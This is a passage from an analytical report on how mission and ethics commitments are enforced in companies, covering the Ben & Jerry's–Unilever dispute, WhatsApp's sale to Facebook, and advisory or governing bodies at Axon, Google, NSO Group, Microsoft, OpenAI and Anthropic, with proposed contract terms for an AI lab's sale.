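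The board voted 5–2 to sue, with Unilever's two appointees opposed (Fortune, 2022). The sale to Zinger had already closed, and the judge declined to block it (Legal Insurrection's *Court Denies Ben & Jerry’s Request to Stop Unilever’s Already-Consummated Sale*). The two sides settled in December 2022. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority over the mission, to buy from Palestinian almond farmers, and to give $5 million to human rights groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal. Unilever could veto her choices on reasonable grounds. It rejected the first groups she named, and an arbitrator ruled in March 2024 that the rejection was reasonable.

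The directors sued again that November. Their account appears in the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026). They allege that Unilever blocked a call for a ceasefire in Gaza, threatened to dismantle the board and sue its members personally, and barred a 2025 Inauguration Day post because it named Donald Trump. They also allege that Unilever forced out the chief executive, David Stever, for cooperating with them, and quote a performance review that criticised him for giving in to the board. Unilever denies censoring the company and maintains that Stever resigned voluntarily.

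In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Within days Magnum introduced a new code of conduct and a nine-year limit for Ben & Jerry's directors that counted years already served. Mittal lost her seat, and two other long-serving directors became ineligible. By late January six of the eight board members had gone, and the two who remained were linked to Magnum and Unilever, as Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported.

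Magnum presented the changes as better governance. It had some basis for a code of conduct, since the 2000 agreement required directors to follow Unilever's. The directors complain that the new code would have given Magnum control of their personal phones, but the passage they quote covers only devices used for company business. The term limit is harder to defend, because the agreement contained no such limit and no majority of the independent directors had asked for anyone's removal.

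### Judge Castel's ruling

On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel, of the federal court in Manhattan, ruled on Unilever and Magnum's request to dismiss most of the lawsuit (case 1:24-cv-08641). The main issue was who could sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's. The company was a party to the merger agreement and could sue over a breach, but its independent directors were not parties, so they had to show that they could bring the case for the company.

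Castel held that they could not. He found the board's powers "limited and outlined exhaustively" (quoted in Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*), and they did not include the right to sue for the company. He acknowledged that this was in tension with the board's authority over the mission. He dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026), these mostly concerned how Ben & Jerry's is run.

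Two claims survived in full, both over payments that Unilever allegedly missed under the 2022 settlement: $2.5 million to Ben & Jerry's and $2 million to support the almond farmers. The directors can pursue this money in their own names, presumably because they signed the settlement themselves. They can also challenge Magnum's new eligibility rules, which is consistent with the exceptions listed in the merger agreement. Magnum replaced Unilever as the main defendant.

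The court never decided whether Unilever had censored anybody. The claims would have failed whether or not Unilever had broken its promise about the social mission.

The directors had argued that this reading makes the promise worthless. If they cannot sue for Ben & Jerry's, the decision to sue falls to Unilever or a chief executive it appoints, and Unilever is unlikely to sue itself. They are right about that consequence, but the parties listed who may enforce which clause, so a judge has good reason to think they left the others out on purpose.

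A court may not intervene in time, even when a claim is strong. In April, according to the campaign newsletter benjerry1, Castel refused to halt a board meeting held without the ousted directors, although he thought Unilever had probably breached the agreement. Five days after the August ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new directors and signalled that it would replace its foundation. Cohen said the appointments were improper, while a company spokesperson said they followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*).

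### The case against the board

Magnum welcomed the ruling. In counterclaims filed on 4 September, it accused Mittal of abusive conduct, of appointing friends to the board, and of channelling about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. Her lawyer called the claims character assassination and a punishment for supporting Palestinian rights (Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry’s Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026)). Mittal is suing both companies for defamation. No court has ruled on the accusations, but they point to a real weakness in the design, because a rule that only a chair's colleagues can remove her protects only the chair if she has filled the board with friends.

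Fried and Reiter object more broadly that directors who choose their own successors and answer to no investor can hurt both the owner and their own cause. The Ben & Jerry's directors' attempt to end sales in the West Bank left them with a seller who no longer needs their permission. Unilever meanwhile lost almost $10 billion in market value in a short period. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of these disputes.

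The financial loss is difficult to attribute, because Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time. Another explanation for the boycott's failure is that the directors had too little power to win the dispute they started, since Unilever could transfer the brand rights over the board's objection. In a separate case brought by shareholders, another federal judge found that Unilever had kept operational control over whether to carry out the boycott (The Forward's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry’s Israel boycott*). A board with a clear right to block the transfer might have achieved its aim, at a still higher cost to Unilever.

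The two sides also disagree about what the mission was. Fried and Reiter argue that it had covered issues like sustainability and philanthropy, and that a stand on Israel was neither traditional nor "nonpartisan", as the company's articles required. But the mission statement attached to the merger agreement also criticised US military spending and endorsed nonviolent ways to achieve peace. Both readings are defensible, which is a serious fault in a clause meant to last forever. A lab sold on the condition that its work "benefits humanity" would have the same problem.

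### WhatsApp's promises to its users

Facebook agreed to buy WhatsApp for $19 billion in February 2014. WhatsApp's founders, Jan Koum and Brian Acton, disliked advertising and collected little data about their users. On the day of the announcement, Koum told users that "nothing" would change for them. Users were not parties to the sale agreement and could not enforce it.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can punish companies for deceiving consumers, tried to give these assurances some legal force. In April 2014 a senior official warned both companies by letter that WhatsApp would have to keep its privacy promises after the sale. WhatsApp would need users' express consent before using data it had already collected in ways that broke those promises.

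In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it would share phone numbers and other account data with Facebook, partly to improve advertising. Existing users had 30 days to opt out of the advertising use, but they could not opt out of the sharing itself. Privacy groups complained to the FTC that an opt-out was not express consent, but the FTC never announced a penalty for the change. European data protection authorities were more effective, and within months Facebook had paused its use of European WhatsApp data for advertising. They were enforcing privacy law, which applied regardless of what the founders had negotiated in the sale.

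The European Commission had reviewed the purchase on competition grounds in 2014. During that review, Facebook said it could not reliably match WhatsApp accounts to Facebook accounts automatically. After the 2016 change, the Commission concluded that the matching had already been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook's staff had known this. In May 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million for giving incorrect or misleading information in its merger application and again in reply to a later question. Facebook said the errors were unintentional.

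The fine was only for what Facebook had told a regulator, not for the data sharing or the broken assurance to users, and the merger's approval remained in place. Facebook's revenue in 2016 was about $27.6 billion, so the fine was less than two days' revenue.

Acton left in 2017. Koum, who had joined Facebook's board after the sale, announced his departure in April 2018. Acton later told Forbes that under the founders' contracts, all their remaining shares would become theirs at once if Facebook began "implementing" ways of making money without their consent. When Acton tried to use this clause, Facebook's lawyers replied that the company was only exploring its options. He chose not to fight and gave up shares worth about $850 million.

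Acton had a right to sue, plenty of money and a personal stake, which few people who object to a buyer's conduct have. But the clause depended on one ambiguous verb, and its remedy, a payment to the founders, would not have protected users. It may still have delayed advertising on WhatsApp, which began only in 2025, in a separate tab from private chats. The founders protected users more durably through encryption, which WhatsApp finished introducing in 2016. It prevented Facebook from reading messages and remained in place after both founders left.

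### Acquisitions that went better

In *Can the Virtuous Mouse and the Wealthy Elephant Live Happily Ever After?* (2008), James Austin and Herman Leonard compared Ben & Jerry's with two other mission-led companies under large owners. The French food group Danone bought Stonyfield Farm, an organic yogurt maker, in stages from 2001, and Colgate-Palmolive bought Tom's of Maine, a toothpaste maker, in 2006.

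Stonyfield's founder, Gary Hirshberg, kept some of the shares, and he kept control of its board as long as the company grew fast enough. He remained chief executive until 2012. The founders of Tom's of Maine also kept a minority stake. These founders could use their votes or shares to resist their new owners from inside the business, so they did not have to rely on a lawsuit.

The buyers also had a commercial reason to keep their promises. People pay more for organic yogurt because they trust how the company makes it, so Danone would have damaged the business it bought by switching to a cheaper recipe. The two cases are therefore weak evidence that similar agreements would work for a research lab. An army does not pay extra for a model because its developers object to weapons, and a military contract may be worth far more than the goodwill the lab would lose by accepting it. Whether an agreement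 appears to work also depends on when it is judged. The Ben & Jerry's agreement looked workable in 2008 but broke down thirteen years later, when keeping the promise first became very expensive.

### Clauses that a research lab would need

A lab's sellers should name who may sue over the use restriction, and state that this person or body can act in the lab's name as well as its own. The workforce terms in the Ben & Jerry's agreement are a useful model, because nobody could amend or waive them without the written consent of the people entitled to enforce them. Their weakness is that they named two individuals who had to act together. The trust suggested earlier, which could not sell its consent, would also not depend on individuals who might retire or die. The directors allege that Unilever's general counsel offered Mittal a prominent post at a nonprofit that Unilever would fund, on condition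 that she resign and her colleagues drop the case.

The right to sue is of little use without money. Cohen told Fortune (2026) that a much bigger opponent has "all the money in the world for lawyers", and that he preferred to fight in public instead. The 2000 agreement required Unilever to pay for any action that Morgan and Furman brought in good faith, whether or not they won. A lab could ask for the same term, with several years' legal costs paid into a separate account at the time of sale so that the buyer cannot withhold the money during a dispute. The money should also cover the directors' defence, since Magnum's counterclaims show that they may be sued themselves.

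Control over appointments has to include control over who is eligible. Magnum could not simply dismiss the independent directors, so it changed the rules on who could serve. An agreement should therefore bar changes to the rules on terms, codes of conduct and quorums without the independent directors' consent. A neutral arbitrator could decide whether to remove a director for misconduct, which would address the complaint that such boards protect their own members. The sellers also need a say in who runs the lab. Unilever's power to choose the chief executive gave it control of the staff, the website and, after Castel's ruling, any lawsuit in the company's name.

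The promise must still apply if the company is resold. The 2000 agreement bound Unilever's successors, and the case against Magnum rests partly on that clause. But in 2022 Unilever got around the board by selling part of the brand without selling Ben & Jerry's itself. A lab's restriction should therefore cover licences and copies of its models as well as the company. It should also cover any merger with the buyer's other research groups, the situation in which DeepMind's promise became unclear, and require notice of any such transfer early enough for a judge to stop it.

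Damages are the hardest part to draft. The surviving payment claims against Unilever come to $4.5 million, which is trivial compared with what the states' divestments threatened. The sellers could fix a larger amount in advance, perhaps as a share of the revenue from the forbidden use. However, American and English courts may refuse to enforce a sum far out of proportion to the interest it protects, and sellers lose little money when a buyer's technology harms strangers. A court order against the forbidden use would therefore protect those strangers better. The 2000 agreement let only the parties seek such orders, so a lab should extend that right to whoever enforces the restriction.

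## Outside advisory boards: Axon, Google's 2019 council and NSO Group

Few companies give outsiders legally enforceable rights. More often, they ask respected people for advice but make the decisions themselves. Axon, the American police technology company, listened to such a board for four years. Google closed its own after nine days. NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, gave a committee the power to reject sales, but outsiders could not check how it used that power.

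All three boards are well known because something went wrong, so they can show how a board loses its influence but not how often such boards fail. Axon's is the most informative because its members published their views both while they were content and after they had left, whereas much of what is known about NSO's committee comes from NSO itself.

### Axon and face recognition

About 94 percent of American police agencies issue Axon's Taser, an electric shock weapon, and the company is also the country's largest maker of police body cameras. It set up its ethics board in 2018 to advise on AI-powered policing products, "not to formally approve particular products", according to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). The board had eleven members at the time, from fields such as computer science, civil liberties and law enforcement. Axon chose the first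 members, who suggested the rest.

Members of Axon's board had good access to information. Axon promised to discuss ethically risky products with them before launch and to explain how its algorithms worked and what data they were trained on. Members could question its engineers, and in the first year Axon never refused a request from them. However, Axon's presentations at first took up so much of each meeting that members had little time to deliberate.

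In return, the members signed non-disclosure agreements. They could discuss a product once Axon had made it public, but not one that Axon abandoned. This meant they could not tell anyone if they had talked Axon out of a product at an early stage, which they considered the best time to do it.

In 2019 the board advised Axon not to develop face matching, which compares a face with a database of known people. The members thought the technology too unreliable for body cameras and were especially worried that it made more mistakes with women and people of colour. Axon agreed, but Rick Smith, its chief executive, promised only that the company would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time". The Policing Project's *Leading producer of police body cameras agrees to keep face recognition off* might have given readers the impression that the commitment was lasting. Smith's statement,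 quoted in Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech*, also mentioned technological limitations.

This success is weaker evidence of the board's influence than it looks, because Axon may have given up something it was not about to do. The company had told the board that none of its staff were working on putting face matching into a product, and a camera's battery could not have powered continuous scanning through an officer's shift. The members later said they had also persuaded Axon to withdraw a new software tool that collected data from social media. That is better evidence because the tool already existed, but only the members' account is public.

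### The vote on Taser drones

In 2021 Axon told its ethics board about Project ION, a Taser that could be mounted on a drone or a robot. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed et al., 2023) describes more than a year of work on it. The members considered a trial limited to one type of use. A Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so officers who face an armed person often use a gun instead. A Taser on a drone might save that person's life.

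The board designed the trial before voting on it. A supervisor would have to approve each shot before the weapon could fire, elected officials would have to authorise the programme, and the public would see footage of every use. Axon could disable the drones of a police force that misused them. The company also agreed to pay for a review of research on whether Tasers reduce violence. The results were mixed. In Chicago, officers with Tasers used force 10 percent more often and did not fire their guns less often, though force declined after Axon changed its training materials. A British study found 23 percent more use of force when officers with Tasers were on shift, but the more aggressive officers may have volunteered for Tasers first.

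In May 2022 the members voted eight to four against the trial, even with every safeguard in place. The minority pointed out that American police shoot and kill over a thousand people a year, and thought a trial in a few cities was worth the risk. The majority doubted that real police forces would follow the rules. The United States has about 18,000 forces, which vary widely in quality, and officers fired by one often find work at another. In Florida, nearly 1,100 previously fired officers were working in an average year.

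The members knew that Axon might run the trial anyway. Instead, on 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Smith announced that Axon would develop Taser drones for schools. Remote operators would fly them using cameras throughout the building. Fortune reported that the operator could ram the drone into the attacker if the Taser failed. The board had never evaluated this use, and for years it had warned Axon against constant live surveillance.

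Axon told the members shortly before the announcement. Barry Friedman, the law professor who chaired the board, told The Markup in *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) that he "begged Rick not to go public" without consulting the board, a step the company's operating principles required. In his defence, Smith said in MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) that the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety.

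Smith also argued for keeping the board advisory. If it could bind the company, he said, he would have to appoint more people sympathetic to the police, which would defeat its purpose. He had a point, because a company can risk appointing harsher critics when it is free to ignore them. But Axon had promised only to ask for the board's opinion, and keeping that promise would have taken a few weeks.

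Nine of the board's twelve members resigned on 6 June. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) records the vote as eight to four, and the former members' later report confirms the total of twelve. Some accounts give eleven, which was the figure in 2019, and Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) gives thirteen. Since only eight members had voted against the trial, at least one who had supported it also resigned. For that member, the broken promise to consult must have mattered more than any objection to armed drones as such.

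Axon then paused the project. The resignations probably contributed, but members of the public were also protesting on social media, and the digital rights group EFF (2022) thanked them. Nobody outside Axon can separate the two effects. It is also unclear how much the company gave up, because Smith told Police Magazine that the school drone was "an idea, not a product" and that the delivery date he had announced was never a real launch timeline.

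### Drones and face recognition after the board

The board disbanded soon after the resignations, and Axon replaced it with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which also cannot forbid anything. According to the former members' report, by January 2023 Smith was talking to teachers and policymakers, hoping to make armed drones more acceptable. The Record also reported that the company was still pursuing the idea. That year Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian company that makes small drones for police and military teams to fly inside buildings. Axon had only paused its project, so the purchase broke no promise, but it gave the company its own drones and engineers.

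In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, became the first in the world to test face recognition on Axon's body cameras. Under the terms in the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025), up to 50 officers wore the cameras for the rest of the month. The software compared faces in the footage to police mugshots but sent the officers no alerts. Trained staff checked the possible matches later. Police1 reported that one watch list held 6,341 people and another held 724 people wanted for serious crimes.

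Axon called the Edmonton facial recognition trial early field research and said it was not launching a product. That description is fair, and a test without live alerts is a relatively safe way to collect the accuracy evidence the board had asked for in 2019. But the board had also wanted an open, democratic debate before any city adopted the technology, and Edmonton's process fell well short of that. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reports that the city's police commission reviewed the plan in September 2025 and raised no objection. Alberta's privacy commissioner warned that the police did not have approval, and the police replied that they only needed to submit an assessment. Software from another company, Corsight AI, did the matching, and a fault stopped it for a week.

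The commission's chair said the police would report on the trial before going any further. In August, *Montreal, Edmonton police adopt AI cameras amid privacy concerns* (Lamont, 2026) described Edmonton's police as one of two Canadian forces that had recently begun testing AI cameras.

Because Smith had said "at this time", Axon could return to face recognition without breaking its word. The board had set conditions for reconsidering it, including much better accuracy and equal performance across races and genders, but by 2025 the board no longer existed to judge whether Axon had met them. Friedman, who could have questioned Axon's engineers six years earlier, told the Associated Press in a story carried by Sentinel Colorado that the company was moving ahead without enough public debate or expert vetting.

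### Google's nine-day council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019, nine months after it published its AI Principles. The council was to "provide a diverse set of perspectives to inform our work" (Google, 2019). Its eight members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the former American diplomat William Burns. Exeter College's *Professor Floridi appointed to Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council* (2019) lists face recognition and fairness in machine learning among the council's topics.

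Two appointments were immediately controversial. Critics objected to Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, because she opposed legal protections for transgender people. Dyan Gibbens ran a drone company, which was sensitive at Google so soon after the revolt over Project Maven. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, announced that he would not serve. By 1 April almost a thousand people, including Google employees and academics, had signed a protest letter, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019).

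Google closed the council on 4 April, before it had met or made any decisions, and nobody found out what internal information its members would have seen. Walker (2019) added a note to his original announcement, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, saying that the council could not work as Google wanted "in the current environment".

Kent Walker, then Google's head of global affairs, was in effect blaming public pressure, and his view has some merit. A council meant to bring diverse perspectives to a company with billions of users can hardly exclude everyone the company's mostly liberal staff dislike. If a thousand signatures can end a council within days, sensible people will hesitate to join the next one, and companies will start seeking advice in private.

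The other explanation is bad design. Google picked all eight members and presented them to its staff as a finished list. In ITPro's *Google launches advisory board to help it develop ethical AI*, Walker said he wanted to "see what agenda they want to set", and only four meetings were planned for the year. The council had no cases to decide and no record, so critics had little to judge it by except its members. A formation committee that consulted staff would probably have discovered the objections before the announcement.

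Axon's experience suggests that design mattered more. Its board also faced criticism from the start. In April 2018 about 40 civil rights groups sent the members an open letter of concern, and most of the campaigners Axon had invited refused to join. The board responded by recruiting more widely and publishing its advice, and it survived for four years. EFF had signed the letter, yet one of its lawyers later served on the board in a personal capacity. The comparison is imperfect because Axon's critics were outsiders who wanted the board to be tougher, while Google's included employees it could not easily replace, who wanted a member removed. Public pressure may well make a board unworkable when it comes from the company's own staff and the board has had no time to earn their respect.

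### NSO Group's committee

NSO Group sells Pegasus, a program that lets a government secretly read the messages on a phone and switch on its microphone. In February 2019, NSO's founders bought the company back with backing from Novalpina Capital, a London private equity firm. That September, NSO published a human rights policy based on the United Nations' principles for business and set up a Governance, Risk and Compliance Committee. It also appointed three outside advisers, including Tom Ridge, a former US secretary of homeland security.

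NSO's committee had more formal power than Axon's board or Google's council. It reviewed proposed sales, could reject them, and could order investigations of suspected misuse. But NSO said it could not see whom its customers were spying on and had to get the records from the customer after someone complained. The committee therefore depended on the accused government for much of its evidence.

In its first transparency report, in June 2021, NSO said it had turned down more than $300 million of business on human rights grounds and had cut off five customers since 2016, at a cost of over $100 million. If those figures are right, NSO gave up far more money than Axon did by pausing a product it had not yet built. But NSO did not name the customers, so outsiders could not check the figures. Some of the rejected sales might have failed anyway, because Israel's defence ministry has to license exports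 of Pegasus.

Less than three weeks later, Amnesty International, the non-profit Forbidden Stories and 17 news organisations published an investigation into Pegasus. They had obtained a list of about 50,000 phone numbers that they believed interested NSO's customers. Amnesty examined 67 of the phones and found traces of infection or attempted infection on 37, including some that belonged to journalists and activists. NSO denied that the list was related to Pegasus targets. Its claims about rejected sales could still be true, since a company can turn away the worst governments and sell to others that also abuse its product.

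The New York Times reported in 2021 that NSO had ended its Saudi contract in late 2018, on the advice of outside ethics advisers, after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. NSO has denied that its technology played any part in the murder. Few advisory boards have persuaded a company to give up a rich customer, but the advisers' success lasted only months. Israel's government encouraged NSO to keep working with the Saudis, and the company resumed that work in 2019 under its new owners.

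Outside institutions did more to restrain NSO. In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put the company on a trade blacklist, which made it hard for American firms to supply it. WhatsApp had sued NSO in 2019 over an attack on about 1,400 of its users, and in May 2025 a jury awarded it $167 million in punitive damages. The judge later cut that to about $4 million but ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp. Court records show that NSO kept using WhatsApp to install Pegasus even after the lawsuit began, when its human rights policy was already in force. The policy mainly covered who bought Pegasus and how they used it, while WhatsApp objected to how NSO broke into phones.

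In October 2025 NSO confirmed that American investors, led by the film producer Robert Simonds, had bought a controlling stake. They can keep, change or abolish whatever committee they inherited.

### Resignation as a sanction

Resigning in public worked quickly at Axon. The nine resignations made a dispute about consultation national news, and the project was on hold within four days of Smith's announcement. In terms of the earlier inequality, the resignations ensured that the override became known (*p*) and added to the damage to Axon's reputation (*R*).

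They could do this only once. After they left, no independent critic with four years' knowledge of Axon had a right to see its next product or be told about it in advance, and the company faced less risk of exposure than before. The members seem to have understood this, since they had stayed when Axon rejected their advice before, presumably because they thought they could do more good inside. Their patience may have led Smith to expect them to tolerate the drones too.

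Board members can threaten to resign repeatedly, but the threat works only while managers believe it. The members pleaded with Smith before his announcement, but he went ahead. Either he did not expect most of them to leave or he thought the publicity was worth losing them. If members agree in advance on what would make them resign and tell management, managers will at least know when to expect resignations.

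Confidentiality can also weaken resignation as a sanction. In 2023 the former members could explain their vote only because Smith had already made the drones public. If Axon had quietly continued with Project ION, they could have resigned but could not have told anyone which product they objected to. Before joining, members should therefore insist on the right to disclose that management has overridden them, even if they cannot describe the product. Under Turner's plan for Google, the yearly report would have revealed overrides without anyone having to resign.

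## Bodies with formal power: Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic

Axon's board could only advise the company or resign. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have set up bodies with the formal power to stop decisions or replace the people who make them.

| Body | What it can do | Source of the power | Who can remove its members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's reviewers of sensitive uses | Restrict or block an AI project | Company policy | Microsoft's managers |
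| OpenAI's non-profit board in 2023 | Dismiss the chief executive | The non-profit's legal control of the business | The board itself |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Halt the release of a model | A 2025 agreement with California's attorney general | The OpenAI Foundation's directors |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect and remove four of seven directors, with a check on one seat | The company's charter | Fellow trustees, who can decline to renew a one-year term |

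### Microsoft's review of sensitive uses

Microsoft's staff must submit an AI project for extra review if it could injure people, threaten their human rights, or affect their legal position or their access to things such as jobs and credit. A team in the company's Office of Responsible AI handles these cases and received more than 900 between 2019 and early 2024. A committee of senior staff called Aether advises on difficult questions. The whole system is based on company policy, which Microsoft can change.

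Microsoft has described refusing a few sales. Eric Horvitz, who helped to lead Aether, said in 2018 that its work had cost the company significant sales, but he did not name the customers. In 2019 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the company had turned down two requests for face recognition because of human rights concerns. A Californian police force had wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers pulled over, and the other request was to put the technology on cameras across the capital of a country with few political freedoms. Smith was campaigning for laws on face recognition at the time, so he had a motive to publicise these cases. Outsiders also have no record of how much Microsoft's sales staff had wanted the work.

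The review did not stop a much larger military project. In November 2018 Microsoft won a US Army contract worth up to $480 million to adapt its HoloLens headsets for combat. Employees who protested a few months later complained that they could not see how Aether worked and that it had clearly failed to prevent weapons development. Chief executive Satya Nadella replied that Microsoft would not withhold technology from the elected institutions that protect democracies. Under that policy, reviewers can attach conditions to a military contract but can hardly reject it for being military.

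In March 2023 Microsoft closed a separate group, its ethics and society team, while laying off 10,000 people. The team had helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. It had about 30 members in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. Journalists obtained a recording of a meeting about that reorganisation, in which an executive told the team that Nadella and the chief technology officer were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers. The team's managers needed nobody's consent to close it. Microsoft kept its formal review because the Office of Responsible AI survived, but it lost people who might have noticed problems before a project reached that review.

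### The Israeli intelligence unit

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian and two Israeli partners reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military eavesdropping agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft had announced in May that an internal review and an outside firm had examined its work for Israel's military and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

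Nine days after the article, Microsoft announced a second inquiry, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September Smith told staff that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for the unit. He said the inquiry had found evidence supporting parts of the article. He also thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get without reading a customer's files. The lawyers had used Microsoft's own accounts, emails and other business records.

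Press reporting therefore led to the withdrawal. The earlier review had missed the problem, but the outside lawyers confirmed enough of the story for Microsoft to act. Employees had also protested for months, and some had occupied Smith's office in August, which must have made the article harder to ignore. There is no public sign that the reviewers of sensitive uses warned about the problem.

The decision still constrained Microsoft, because it cut off services that a paying customer was using. But The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data elsewhere within days of the August article, and Microsoft kept other contracts with Israel's military. Like NSO, Microsoft could not easily see what its customer was doing, so a reviewer who approved the original sale might have had no reason to review it again. In November 2025 the company gave employees a new channel for reporting possible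 misuse of its technology, which at least addresses that weakness.

Smith had justified the withdrawal with a rule that Microsoft does not help anyone conduct mass surveillance of civilians. The following spring, according to Nolan, Microsoft was among the companies that accepted "any lawful use" terms from the Pentagon. The rule could conflict with those terms, since US agencies may lawfully buy and combine personal data in bulk. Neither Microsoft nor the Pentagon has explained which would take precedence.

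### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and later created a business that investors could fund. The non-profit's directors controlled that business. They chose their own successors, had a duty to the mission of benefiting humanity, and did not answer to investors. This was close to the strongest safeguard in the earlier ranking, a separate entity with power over a company's managers.

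On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, the chief executive, because he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Four days later he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

No court reversed Altman's dismissal, and nobody seriously disputed the directors' right to make it. But Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire him and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's existing technology and the computers to run it, so the employees could have resumed much of their work quickly. Many also stood to make money from a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion, and the crisis had put the sale in doubt.

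The directors could lawfully have held out, but the company would have had hardly any staff left. A rich company was ready to provide OpenAI's employees with money and computers. DeepMind's founders had lacked both, which made a similar threat against Google harder to carry out.

The directors also handled the dismissal badly. They gave staff almost no evidence for their accusation. Ilya Sutskever, a director and the company's chief scientist, had written a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct and voted to remove him, but three days later he signed the employees' letter. A better-prepared board might have kept more staff on its side, but the share sale and Microsoft's offer would still have given employees strong reasons to want Altman back.

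OpenAI later commissioned an independent review, which attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about AI safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The two accounts are compatible, since directors cannot oversee safety if they cannot trust what managers tell them. The episode is strong evidence that a board can fail to remove a popular chief executive, but much weaker evidence that it could not have delayed a model, because the board was not trying to stop a particular product or contract.

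### OpenAI's safety committee

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 percent of the shares but can appoint and remove every director. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, had to be satisfied before the change could go ahead, which allowed them to obtain conditions.

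Under the agreement with California, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Delaware's conditions require the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, on questions of safety and security.

These terms partly solve two problems that defeated the directors of Ben & Jerry's. A public official can enforce them, so the committee does not depend on a right to sue in the company's name. OpenAI also cannot buy the official's consent the way an acquirer might buy a waiver from a lab's founders. But attorneys general have other cases, small budgets and elections to win, and they may be slow to confront one of their state's most valuable companies.

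The committee is less independent of the business than its powers suggest. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". But Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, may observe the company's board but not vote. Normally, an internal group assesses each model's risks, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe to release.

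The committee is not publicly known to have used its power to halt a release. In November 2025, Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could ask for a delay until the company reduced a risk, but he declined to say whether it had ever done so.

The committee also has no known role in OpenAI's 2026 contract with the Pentagon. OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's limits on military use, then agreed to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Nolan reports that employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Altman apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it, evidently because of pressure from staff and customers. The committee might not have had grounds to intervene, because its clearest power is over releases, and a contract can cover models the company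 has already released.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Several former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and in 2023 the company created a trust to keep its board committed to its mission. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and can elect and remove a growing number of its directors through a special class of stock, Class T. The trust's designers called it "a kind of modest experiment" in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent, but only with a supermajority that grows over time.

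The exact terms of that escape clause are secret. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) examined the charter in force in early October 2026 and found no clause that let other shareholders override the trust, so any such clause must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, also complains about the secrecy and adds that the trust can block some major decisions.

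Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and the trust kept its right to elect four of the seven directors. The general shareholder vote elects the other three, and a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1 percent of that vote, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). While the founders agree with one another, a raider could buy every share on the stock market and still not elect a director, so the kind of takeover that Hart and Zingales feared is practically impossible. If the founders are deadlocked, their share follows the public's vote, and it disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

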